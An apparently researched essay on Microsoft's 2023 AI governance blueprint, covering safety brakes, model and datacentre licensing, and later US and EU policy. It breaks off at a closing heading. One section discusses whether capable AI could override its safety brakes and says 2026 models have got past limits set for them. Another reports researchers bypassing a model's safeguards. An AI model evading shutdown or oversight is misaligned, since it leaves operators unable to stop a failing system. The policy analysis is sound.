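# Microsoft's 2023 "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future"

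## What did Microsoft propose in May 2023, and why then?

*Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* is a report on AI regulation that Microsoft published on 25 May 2023. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, wrote the foreword and presented the report in Washington the same day. Part 1, the blueprint itself, contains five proposals to governments and Microsoft's promises about its own conduct. Part 2 describes how the company governs AI internally through its principles, its engineering standard, and the committees and staff who apply them.

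OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier. GPT-4 is a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that other people can put to many different uses. Microsoft had a large commercial stake in it. The company had first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and was by now its main investor. According to *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), OpenAI trained GPT-4 west of Des Moines, Iowa, on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. Microsoft then ran the model on its Azure cloud and sold customers access to it. GeekWire noted that Microsoft was also announcing a Copilot assistant for Windows in the week it launched the blueprint.

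Meanwhile, the White House had begun asking for commitments. On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. According to the White House (2023), they discussed openness about AI systems, ways to test them, and their security against attack, and officials urged the companies to follow existing federal guidance on AI risk. Harris said afterwards that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. WilmerHale's *White House Announces Initiatives to Promote “Responsible” AI Innovation* (2023) discussed her remark alongside signs that the administration was open to further regulation. Smith explicitly presented several of Microsoft's promises as a response to the meeting.

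On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He said his first step would be "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*). The agency could be American or global and could revoke licences, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM instead asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has founded AI companies, complained that OpenAI had become "largely beholden to Microsoft" and wanted independent scientists to examine models before release.

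Nine days later Smith endorsed Altman's licensing agency, though his position on everyday uses of AI was closer to Montgomery's. Altman's enthusiasm for the agency later faded. He and Smith both testified before the Senate in May 2025, and Fortune (2025) called Altman's message "worlds away" from the one he had given in 2023.

The five points of the blueprint, in plain words, were these:

1. Build on safety frameworks that governments have already written, above all the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
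2. Require safety brakes, meaning built-in ways for people to slow or shut off a misbehaving system, where AI controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid or the water supply.
3. Fit the law to the "technology stack", the layers from which companies build an AI service. Existing law would mostly do for applications. A new agency would license the few most advanced foundation models, which Microsoft called highly capable models, and the datacentres that host them.
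4. Tell the public more about AI systems, and give academics and nonprofits access to models and computing that they could not otherwise afford.
5. Form public-private partnerships that use AI against the social problems that new technology brings.

Points two and three would have needed new laws and a new regulator. Microsoft could do much of the rest alone, or a president could order it.

### Smith's case for regulation

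Smith begins by recalling that, a little over a decade earlier, technologists and commentators had gushed about social media's role in spreading democracy during the Arab Spring. Within five years, it was also being used as a weapon against democracy. He concludes that people should look for a technology's dangers while they are still excited about it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal and Marcus had both compared AI with social media at the hearing that month, Marcus more harshly. He spoke of bad early decisions that "got locked in", and of technology companies whose plan amounted to "trust us". Smith blames hostile outsiders and general over-optimism, and does not discuss what the social media companies chose to build.

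Smith's positive argument rests on accountability. Microsoft had adopted six ethical principles for AI in 2018, and Smith calls accountability the "bedrock" of the others. He means that machines must stay under effective human oversight, and that the people who design and run them must answer to everyone else. He argues that no person, government, company or product should be above the law, so the makers of AI cannot be accountable unless the law binds their decisions. Companies therefore should not be the only ones to set the guardrails. In *Governing AI*, the podcast recording of his launch speech, Smith says that even a good internal programme is "not enough". The blueprint also gives a more practical reason for regulation. In Smith's view, the leading American developers had so far held themselves to high safety standards, but their restraint does not stop a careless or malicious developer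 elsewhere.

This is a good argument for having law, but it doesn't settle which law. Someone could accept every step and still prefer IBM's rules for particular uses. Smith also thinks existing statutes already cover many cases. For example, a bank that discriminates in its mortgage lending breaks the law whether or not software made the decision. To justify licences on the basis of accountability, he needs further claims about the most capable models, chiefly that their abilities are hard to predict and that some developers will misuse them or underestimate the dangers.

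### The NIST framework and federal purchasing

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, as Congress had directed in a 2020 act. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation decides who is responsible, works out what could go wrong, tests for it, and acts on the results.

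Microsoft promised to implement the framework across all its AI services over the summer of 2023. This required fairly little new work, because Microsoft had helped develop the framework and its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, was already closely aligned with it.

The promise on red teaming was more detailed. Red teams attack a system to find its faults before someone else does. Microsoft said that qualified experts independent of the product team would do this for high-risk systems before deployment, a practice it borrowed from financial services. Experts from elsewhere in Microsoft would count as independent. The company also promised to measure faults specific to generative AI, such as answers that the model's source material does not support, and to work with other developers on standards for highly capable models.

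Microsoft wanted the government to issue an executive order on procurement. Under the order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, would tell them to buy AI for "critical decision systems" only from suppliers that had attested to following the NIST framework. Microsoft defined critical decision systems as those that could meaningfully affect the public's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services. A new programme office for the framework could set the minimum standard. OMB and the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, would draft model contract language. Agencies would also have to apply the framework to AI they developed themselves.

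Suppliers would make the attestation themselves, as they already did for cybersecurity. That would have made the scheme quick to start, but also easy to satisfy because Microsoft's sketch included no outside auditor.

There is a fair amount of evidence on the company's own promises. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) organizes its account of the company's risk work by the framework's four functions. The company's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Staff supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses in the year to June 2026, nearly three times the pace of the 11 months before the blueprint, when they supported almost 150. These figures are Microsoft's own and measure activity, so an outsider cannot tell from them whether every high-risk system faced an independent red team before release, as the company had promised. On common standards, Microsoft's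 *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) lists evaluation work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and with government institutes in Australia, Singapore and the UK, as well as work on cyber benchmarks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

The federal government has since put conditions on the AI it buys, though mostly not the ones Microsoft suggested. According to the OECD's summary, a 2025 OMB memorandum called for contracts that stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data, and for protections against dependence on a single vendor. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to make compliance with those principles a condition of contracts for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Vendors must explain how they built, trained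 and modified a model, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, but the guidance does not bar agencies from buying any particular model.

GSA then drafted a contract clause of its own, and Microsoft was among the companies that objected. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Palantir worried most about models from third parties and open-source developers. Commenters said the draft put duties on firms that could not control the model or never saw the government's data. Although Microsoft had asked for procurement conditions in 2023, its complaint is consistent with the blueprint, where it argued that each company's legal duties should match its role in the technology stack.

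The revised clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) sets out its main terms in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased or weakens safety guardrails. The government may run its own automated tests and may suspend use of the model at any time.

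The law firm Wiley adds, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, that contractors must show compliance partly through attestations from their subcontractors. Microsoft had also proposed attestations, but it wanted suppliers to attest to their use of the NIST framework, whereas these subcontractors attest to compliance with GSA's clause. The clause covers products that use a language model to handle government data, while Microsoft would have selected systems by their effect on people's rights and opportunities. In one respect GSA has gone further than Microsoft asked, since the government can now test a model without relying on the vendor's word.

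### Transparency and access to computing

Microsoft committed to publishing an annual report on how it manages AI and has kept to this reasonably well. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) dates the first edition to May 2024 and introduces the second, published in June 2025. The third followed more than 14 months later, in September 2026, so the reports are not strictly annual, but one has appeared in every calendar year since the first.

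In the 2026 edition, Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, besides the sensitive-use reviews, and more than 11,000 submissions to its security response centre in 2025. It also rewrote its Responsible AI Standard during the year to treat models, platform services and applications separately. Microsoft chooses what to count, which limits how far readers can use the report to hold it to account. Smith had hoped that other developers would publish similar reports so that they could be compared. The closest step Microsoft describes in 2026 is its part in an informal OECD-led task force that wrote a second version of a common reporting framework under the Hiroshima AI Process.

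Microsoft also committed to "support" a public national registry of high-risk AI systems, which only a government could set up. People could use the registry to look up where and in what context a system was in use, and what its operators had done to keep it safe and respectful of rights, all in language for non-specialists. Smith pointed to Amsterdam's Algorithm Register as a model. Microsoft's third transparency commitment, which it could carry out itself, was to continue designing its products so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and what the system can and cannot do. Smith also favoured labels on AI-generated content, which would require new legislation.

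The access proposals responded to the cost of training large models, which had become so high that universities risked dropping out of the research, including research into how commercial models behave. In 2020 Congress had ordered a plan for a shared facility, and in January 2023 a federal task force delivered one for a National AI Research Resource, which would offer academics computing power, data, software and testing tools. Microsoft endorsed the plan and offered to explore taking part in a pilot. It also suggested opening the resource to universities in allied countries such as Japan and the UK. Smith's argument at the launch was partly financial. Congress was then fighting over the debt limit, and he pointed out that allies could share the cost.

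The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, and Microsoft was among the companies that contributed to it. The pilot is some way short of the national computing resource funded by Congress that Smith had endorsed in 2023.

Microsoft also promised to spend more on its own academic programmes, through which outside researchers could use its models and OpenAI's, and to provide free and low-cost AI tools for nonprofits. The researchers would get access through an API, a connection that lets them send a model questions and receive its answers while the model stays on Microsoft's servers. This is enough to study how a model behaves but much less useful for studying why, because researchers never see its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Smith noted that many experts thought keeping weights secret was essential to security. The arrangement also lets a company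 control access for the academics who are supposed to help hold it accountable. A publicly funded computing resource would ease that problem only for models that researchers could run on it themselves.

### Partnerships

The fifth point is the vaguest. Smith asked for no new law here and set no targets. He named broad aims (protecting democracy and fundamental rights, spreading AI skills, sustainability) and took his method from two earlier cases.

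One partnership was the Christchurch Call. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in March 2019 and broadcast the attack online, governments and technology companies took two months to agree on joint action against the spread of such videos. The other was the defence of Ukraine, where companies had helped to repel cyberattacks and keep public services online. Microsoft valued its own contribution at $450 million. Smith concluded that partnerships work when they take on a specific problem and include governments, companies and civil society groups. Both cases fit that description, but each began with an emergency that made the task obvious, which is missing from broad goals such as "inclusive growth" or "sustainability".

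The most concrete proposal addressed faked images and video. Microsoft had co-founded a coalition with Adobe, the BBC and others to write a technical standard for recording where media came from, and it said it would attach these records to the output of its image tools Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer. In its 2026 report, the company describes extending the records, along with watermarks, to more products. It also reports newer partnerships against fraud, including one with AARP, the American association for older people, to warn AARP members about scams.

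## How would safety brakes on infrastructure AI work?

Microsoft's second proposal was to require by law safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure. Smith introduces it with the story of Elisha Otis, who was trying to sell elevators to a public that thought them too dangerous. At the 1854 World's Fair in New York, Otis cut the cable holding his elevator above a crowd. The brake caught it at once, and people began to trust elevators. Smith sees the same pattern in household circuit breakers, emergency brakes on school buses, and systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

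Otis's brake did not depend on the cable, so it still worked when the cable failed. A brake on an AI system likewise has to work when the AI fails. However, an AI failure can be harder to notice than a severed cable, because a system that has started to go wrong may look normal for some time. A sufficiently capable AI could also take the brake into account when choosing what to do, which a falling elevator car cannot do. Smith raises this last problem himself, but only after setting out the proposal.

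### The four steps

The government would start by defining which systems need brakes. In the US, the Secretary of Homeland Security already identifies critical infrastructure, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists 16 sectors, including energy, communications and emergency services. Smith does not want brakes on all the AI in those sectors, since much of it does low-risk office work. As a starting point for discussion, he suggests covering systems that:

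- take decisions or actions affecting large networks;
- handle physical inputs and outputs;
- work autonomously or semi-autonomously; and
- could well cause large-scale physical, economic or environmental harm.

The "and" is Smith's, so a system would have to meet all four criteria.

Developers would then have to build the brakes into their systems. Smith expects the details to vary, but he says every system should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and must be able to disengage or deactivate if it behaves in unintended ways. He is inconsistent about who would have this duty, since he assigns it to operators, such as a power company, in his foreword and to developers in the detailed proposal. The difference would matter after an accident, and a utility can't easily build a brake into software it buys.

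The third step would require operators to test and monitor the AI. They would have to test it in the setting where they meant to use it, even if the underlying model had already passed more general tests. Smith adds that it should be "provable" that humans can remain in control at all times. Nobody can yet prove how a large neural network will behave in every situation, so a strict reading of this requirement would keep such networks out of control rooms. The requirement could be met if the proof had to cover only the brake, since engineers can show that a switch cuts a circuit.

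Finally, these systems could run only in licensed AI datacentres. The datacentre's operator would have duties such as security, and would need its own means of intervening if the application's brakes failed. Microsoft, as a large datacentre owner, stood to gain from such a rule. But Smith says the licensee need not be a big cloud company, because a utility could build its own datacentre and qualify. In that case the datacentre's brake would be less independent, since the same company would be responsible for both brakes.

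### An AI that balances a grid

Suppose a utility uses AI to balance load on a regional electricity grid. Supply has to match demand almost exactly from second to second. When generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops. If it drops far enough, protective equipment disconnects customers and power stations, and the disconnections can spread into a blackout. The AI reads measurements from across the network, predicts demand over the next few minutes, and directs power stations and batteries to raise or lower their output.

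The same utility also has a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Smith gives customer service agents as an example of AI that does not need the same safety measures, and his criteria support this.

| Criterion | Grid-balancing AI | Customer-service chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on a large network | Yes, its orders change power flows across a region | No, it answers one customer at a time |
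| Handles physical inputs and outputs | Yes, it reads sensors and commands equipment | No, it takes in text and produces text |
| Works autonomously or semi-autonomously | Yes, even if a person approves each order | Often |
| Could cause large-scale harm | Yes, a blackout can stop hospitals and water pumps | Unlikely, though it may give bad advice about a bill |

The chatbot would be a different case if the utility let it switch customers' electricity on and off through their smart meters. A fault could then affect thousands of homes, even though the language model was the same.

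Suppose that faulty sensors report falling demand when demand is rising. The AI orders power stations to cut their output, and the grid's frequency starts to drop. The brake inside the application should detect that the AI's orders are making things worse, stop sending them, and alert the control room. If the brake fails, an operator who sees the frequency on a separate display can disengage the AI by hand. If the software does not respond to that command, the datacentre's staff can cut the AI's connection to the grid.

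Smith does not explain who could order the datacentre's staff to act, or how the staff would recognise a failure themselves. Faults on a grid can spread within seconds, so a brake that depends on a phone call may act too late. It would be more useful against a slow failure, such as an AI that keeps choosing risky settings over several days.

Otis's problem was also easier because a stopped elevator is safe, whereas stopping a grid causes the blackout that the brake is meant to prevent. Cutting off the AI therefore helps only if something else takes over at once. Power stations have simple automatic controls that correct small imbalances, and human dispatchers can give the larger orders, as they did before the AI was introduced. But the utility has to keep enough dispatchers on shift and make them practise, and the longer the AI performs well, the harder that expense is to justify. A second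 off-switch also adds a risk, because a mistaken or malicious shutdown at one datacentre could remove the balancing AI from every utility it serves.

Smith asks for "resilience" in general terms but does not specify a fallback. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) was better on this point. As introduced, it would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause and test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

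### Could an AI get round its brakes?

Smith fairly states the objection that an AI more capable than humans might override its brakes, or predict how people would respond at every step and work around them. An ordinary load-balancing program could do neither, since it only calculates power flows. The objection matters if a utility gives the job to a general-purpose model that can write code and pursue a goal over many steps. Smith had such cases in mind, since he wanted licensing partly to keep the grid under control when highly capable models play "a central role" in running it.

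Smith replied that the models of the day could not evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for this and other dangerous capabilities, and by his account it concluded that neither model was capable enough. The center's evaluation team, now METR, had described the work in *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* on 17 March 2023. For later models, Smith relied on more testing and on licences.

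These results were fairly good evidence that no model then on the market would outwit control-room operators. But the testers may have underestimated what GPT-4 could do, because OpenAI had not let them fine-tune it, meaning train it further for the task. They also tested general abilities, while Smith's third step requires operators to test an AI as part of the particular system it will run.

Smith's reply no longer works, because models of 2026 have got past limits that people set for them, both in tests and in real incidents. He was careful to say that he was describing the facts "as they stand today", although he repeated the passage almost word for word in an edition for Japan later in 2023. Licensing is the only part of his answer left. It might keep a dangerous model from being used to control infrastructure, but it would not make the brake on that model work.

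A switch that physically blocks the AI's commands will still work however capable the AI is, as long as the AI cannot access the switch and people know when to use it. The weakest part of Smith's design is the requirement that a system detect its own unintended behaviour, because the system may have failed in a way that prevents it from doing so. Operators would need measurements that do not pass through the AI and a brake that does not depend on it.

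### What the law requires so far

In *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, Smith (2023) called for steps towards safety brakes before the EU's AI Act came into force. He wanted the G7 countries to include the brakes in a voluntary code and then write them into their national systems.

The EU's AI Act is the closest law to the blueprint's proposal. It treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's oversight rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require that the people overseeing such a system be able to override its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a grid, requiring a safe state is better than simply requiring that the AI be deactivated. The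 article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output, which is a danger for a dispatcher who has approved hundreds of good suggestions in a row.

These duties are less strict than Smith's in some respects. They apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the AI's supplier may leave some measures to the company that uses it. Article 14 does not require a second brake at the datacentre.

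These duties also don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for infrastructure AI to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility could therefore install a grid-balancing AI in 2027 and run it for years without having to meet these duties.

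Whether the Act would cover that AI depends on fine distinctions. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to its draft guidelines, excludes a system that forecasts energy demand. It also excludes one that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm is not direct, though the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. It includes an AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but excludes another anomaly detector whose findings a human operator checks. It is hard to see how a utility would tell these two detectors apart.

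The July regulation helps a little by specifying that AI used only to optimise performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that sends instructions to power stations probably falls within that exception, since a blackout can kill people. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines also require that the company using the AI be one that the authorities have designated as a "critical entity". The same software used by another company would fall outside the infrastructure category. Smith's criteria depend only on the system and the harm it could do, which makes more sense for a network where one company's failure can spread to its neighbours.

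In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security issued voluntary guidance on AI for infrastructure operators. Montana came close to a binding shutdown requirement, but legislators removed it from the bill, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports. The Mackinac Center's *Right to Compute Moves Forward in Other States* wrongly describes a shutdown mechanism as part of the Montana law.

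Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) instead requires a company that puts AI in control of critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy, and only "after deploying the system". The company must consider the NIST framework or another recognised standard when writing the policy. The duty applies only to AI that makes, or substantially influences, a "consequential decision". The Act doesn't define that phrase, so a utility could argue that balancing load doesn't count. The legislators, like Smith, left out chatbots, but only those with an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content.

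The Act may even make a shutdown rule harder to introduce later. It mainly protects the private use of computing from state and local government, which may restrict that use only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The original bill named the ability to shut down infrastructure AI as an example of such an interest, but legislators replaced that example with the risk management policy in the final text. The list of such interests is not exhaustive, so Montana could still require a brake, but the state would have to justify it without the first draft's explicit support.

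## How would licences, customer checks and a new agency fit together?

Under Smith's plan, licensed datacentres would provide a second brake on AI that controls infrastructure. Their larger role would be to help the government enforce licences for the most capable models.

Smith describes an AI service as a stack of five layers. From the bottom up, these are the datacentre, the software that speeds up training, the trained model, the API through which customers reach the model, and the application people use, such as ChatGPT. His rules cover three of these layers. They apply existing law to applications and require separate licences for highly capable models and for the datacentres beneath them.

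Smith has a good reason for leaving applications to existing law. The same model can write a party invitation or analyse a drug trial, and often nobody can test for harm until a company has built the product. The Food and Drug Administration already judges drug trials, so he wanted it to hire people who understand AI. This works only if agencies can find them. In Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute notes that less than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government.

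### Why license a datacentre?

OpenAI's supercomputer in Iowa had 10,000 graphics chips and more than 285,000 processor cores, and each server of graphics chips could exchange data at 400 gigabits a second. The machine ranked among the world's top five supercomputers when it opened in 2020. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4 without a machine like this. Few companies own such machines, and they are hard to hide, so a regulator could hope to monitor them all.

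The argument is weaker after training. Smith acknowledges that running a finished model takes less specialised equipment, and Microsoft was already running GPT-4 in several countries. He is also inconsistent about which datacentres need a licence. His diagram covers training and deployment, but his text refers to "testing or deployment". The scheme makes sense only if it includes training, when developers most need the rare machines.

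To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety architecture, and perhaps show that it complied with export controls. It would then have to exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator.

### Which models would need one?

Smith wanted to license only the few models at the frontier, so the law would need a way to identify them. A compute threshold would select models by how much computation was used to train them, and a capability threshold would select them by what they can do in areas that matter to safety and security.

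Compute is easy to measure, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But Smith expected compute to become a worse guide to capability as better algorithms did more with the same amount. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds that a developer can keep a training run just under a compute threshold, or improve a finished model with further training that uses little compute. Capability is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to decide which abilities count and how to test for them. Smith would therefore start with a compute threshold, for which he gives no number, and move to capability "in short order".

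Smith could not have dropped compute altogether. Developers cannot test a model before they train it, and he says that large models had shown abilities their developers neither predicted nor saw in smaller ones. A duty that applies before training has to depend on something the developer already knows, and compute is the obvious candidate.

Governments soon set numerical thresholds for training compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act used 10²⁵, a tenth as many. A machine with 10,000 chips, each doing 100 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in just under four months and the American one in a little over three years. GPT-4, Smith's own example of a highly capable model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by outside estimates, which would put it above the EU threshold but well below the American one.

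Neither threshold triggers a licence requirement. The American order required developers to report to the government. The EU's Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, call such thresholds arbitrary because they are based only on computing power. This is a bit unfair to the EU, whose Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Microsoft now judges its own models by capability. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff watch the most capable models for early signs of high-risk abilities and assess a model more deeply if they find any.

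### The licence and the agency

The developer of a highly capable model would have to:

- notify the regulator before a large training run;
- assess the model's risks, looking for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities;
- have internal and external experts test it extensively before release;
- go through several checkpoints along the way;
- limit deployment according to the risk, and to how well users and regulators could manage what remained; and
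- monitor the model after release, to make sure that its guardrails work and people stay in control.

Smith says very little about the agency that would judge all this. "We would benefit from a new agency," he said at the launch, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Calls for a New US Agency and Licensing for AI* (2023). The blueprint adds only that the agency would set up and oversee the licensing regime. Smith does not say whether it could stop a training run, fine a developer or withdraw a licence, although Altman had told the Senate that the agency he proposed should be able to revoke licences. Smith also does not mention a deadline for decisions or a right of appeal. He promises Microsoft's help in defining the threshold and the licence requirements. Governments needed that expertise, but future licensees would have helped write their own conditions.

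Beier and MacCarthy's own licensing proposal fills in some of the gaps. Independent auditors would examine each frontier model against standards from a neutral technical body such as NIST, and a submitted audit would count as approved after a fixed time. The deadline would protect developers from a slow regulator, but it could let a dangerous model through if the agency were short of staff. Current funding gives some reason to worry about this. Axios reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, has an operating budget of $15 million, and the Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its duties under Trump's AI plan.

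### Know your cloud, your customer and your content

Banks must verify who their customers are, judge how risky each one is, and watch for suspicious transactions. Smith turns this know-your-customer (KYC) rule into three duties for AI, which he calls KY3C.

"Know your cloud" would require a model's developer to use only licensed datacentres. The developer could choose among several suppliers or get a licence for its own datacentre. The datacentre's operator would help to confirm that the developer had its licences, and might have to report any computing use that looked like a large training run. This cross-check is the best part of the scheme, because a developer who skipped the advance notice would still have to find an operator willing to risk its own licence.

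Responsibility for "know your customer" checks is less settled. In his foreword, Smith gives the duty to whichever company deals directly with the customer, which could be the developer, the application's provider or the cloud operator. In the detailed proposal, he gives it to the cloud operator. The duty is meant for "sensitive uses", which he does not define, and he leaves open who should collect and keep the customers' data. A cloud operator may know only the software company that rents its service, and not the people who use the software. Several companies could end up storing the same identity documents if they all check everyone, or perhaps nobody would check if each relies on the next.

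"Know your content" is meant to protect the public. Video and audio files produced by AI, and certain kinds of original content altered by it, would carry a label or other mark disclosing this. Smith would require such marks in "important scenarios", but he does not say who would be responsible for a missing label.

Microsoft planned to cryptographically sign the origin records its image tools produce, so that software could detect later tampering. This helps publishers who want readers to trust a picture. But a fraudster can remove the record by taking a screenshot, or use a tool that never adds one, so viewers can't infer anything about an image's origin from a missing record.

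### One model, from training to sale

Suppose a fictional company, Northfield, plans to train a model above the compute threshold. It notifies the agency and gets a licence to develop the model. It then rents a licensed datacentre, whose operator verifies Northfield's identity, checks its licence, and also reports the training run to the agency. At a checkpoint halfway through training, testers find that the model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Northfield has to tell the agency, because Smith wants licensees to share safety developments promptly. He does not say whether the agency could then order Northfield to stop.

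Suppose the agency lets the training finish. Northfield's staff and outside experts test the model, and the agency licenses it for certain uses, with its hacking abilities available only to approved security firms. Northfield then sells access to a company that makes software for hospitals. Either Northfield or the cloud operator checks the company's identity. If the software helps doctors diagnose patients, existing laws on medical devices and privacy apply. If it makes a video with a synthetic doctor, the video carries a label. Northfield keeps monitoring the model and tells the agency when a user finds a way round the guardrails.

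Most of the checks after training depend on the model staying in a licensed datacentre. But a model's weights can be stored as files, which Smith says are "currently trivial" to move across borders. If a thief copied Northfield's weights to a country without licences, the limits on use and the customer checks would stop working there. Smith proposes better datacentre security and cooperation between countries, but neither would recover the stolen files.

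Northfield could also publish the weights itself. Smith does not discuss this, but a licence that allows deployment only in licensed datacentres would seem to forbid it. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

Biden's 2023 order covered some of the early steps in Northfield's story. He used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers above the threshold report on their training and share safety test results. These included tests of whether users could trick a model into bypassing its guardrails. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters. But a company that reported alarming results could still release its model. According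 to Axios, Republicans and the industry considered this use of the Act an overreach. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was narrower than KY3C because it did not apply to American customers. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office, and it appears not to have done so since.

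Trump's own order came after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June, set up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

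The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licence this way without a statute. Lawfare notes that NIST is only consulted on the tests. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order.

Early readings of the executive order differed. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as a sign that the administration had little interest in regulating. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing regime in practice, and by late June events had made this second reading seem more plausible.

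### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected partners in cyber defence. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either version, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

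The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. This suggests that this particular bypass added little danger.

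Commerce told Anthropic by letter that it now needed an export licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this was lawful. Export rules can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, but someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights or code. The letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the licence requirement covered foreigners from everywhere.

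On 26 June Commerce let a list of organisations use Mythos again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

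Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that he reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments.

OpenAI went through a different process. At the government's request, it first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials, and it prepared a public launch for July. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, notes that the government had published no standard for how it treated either company.

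### Is this licensing?

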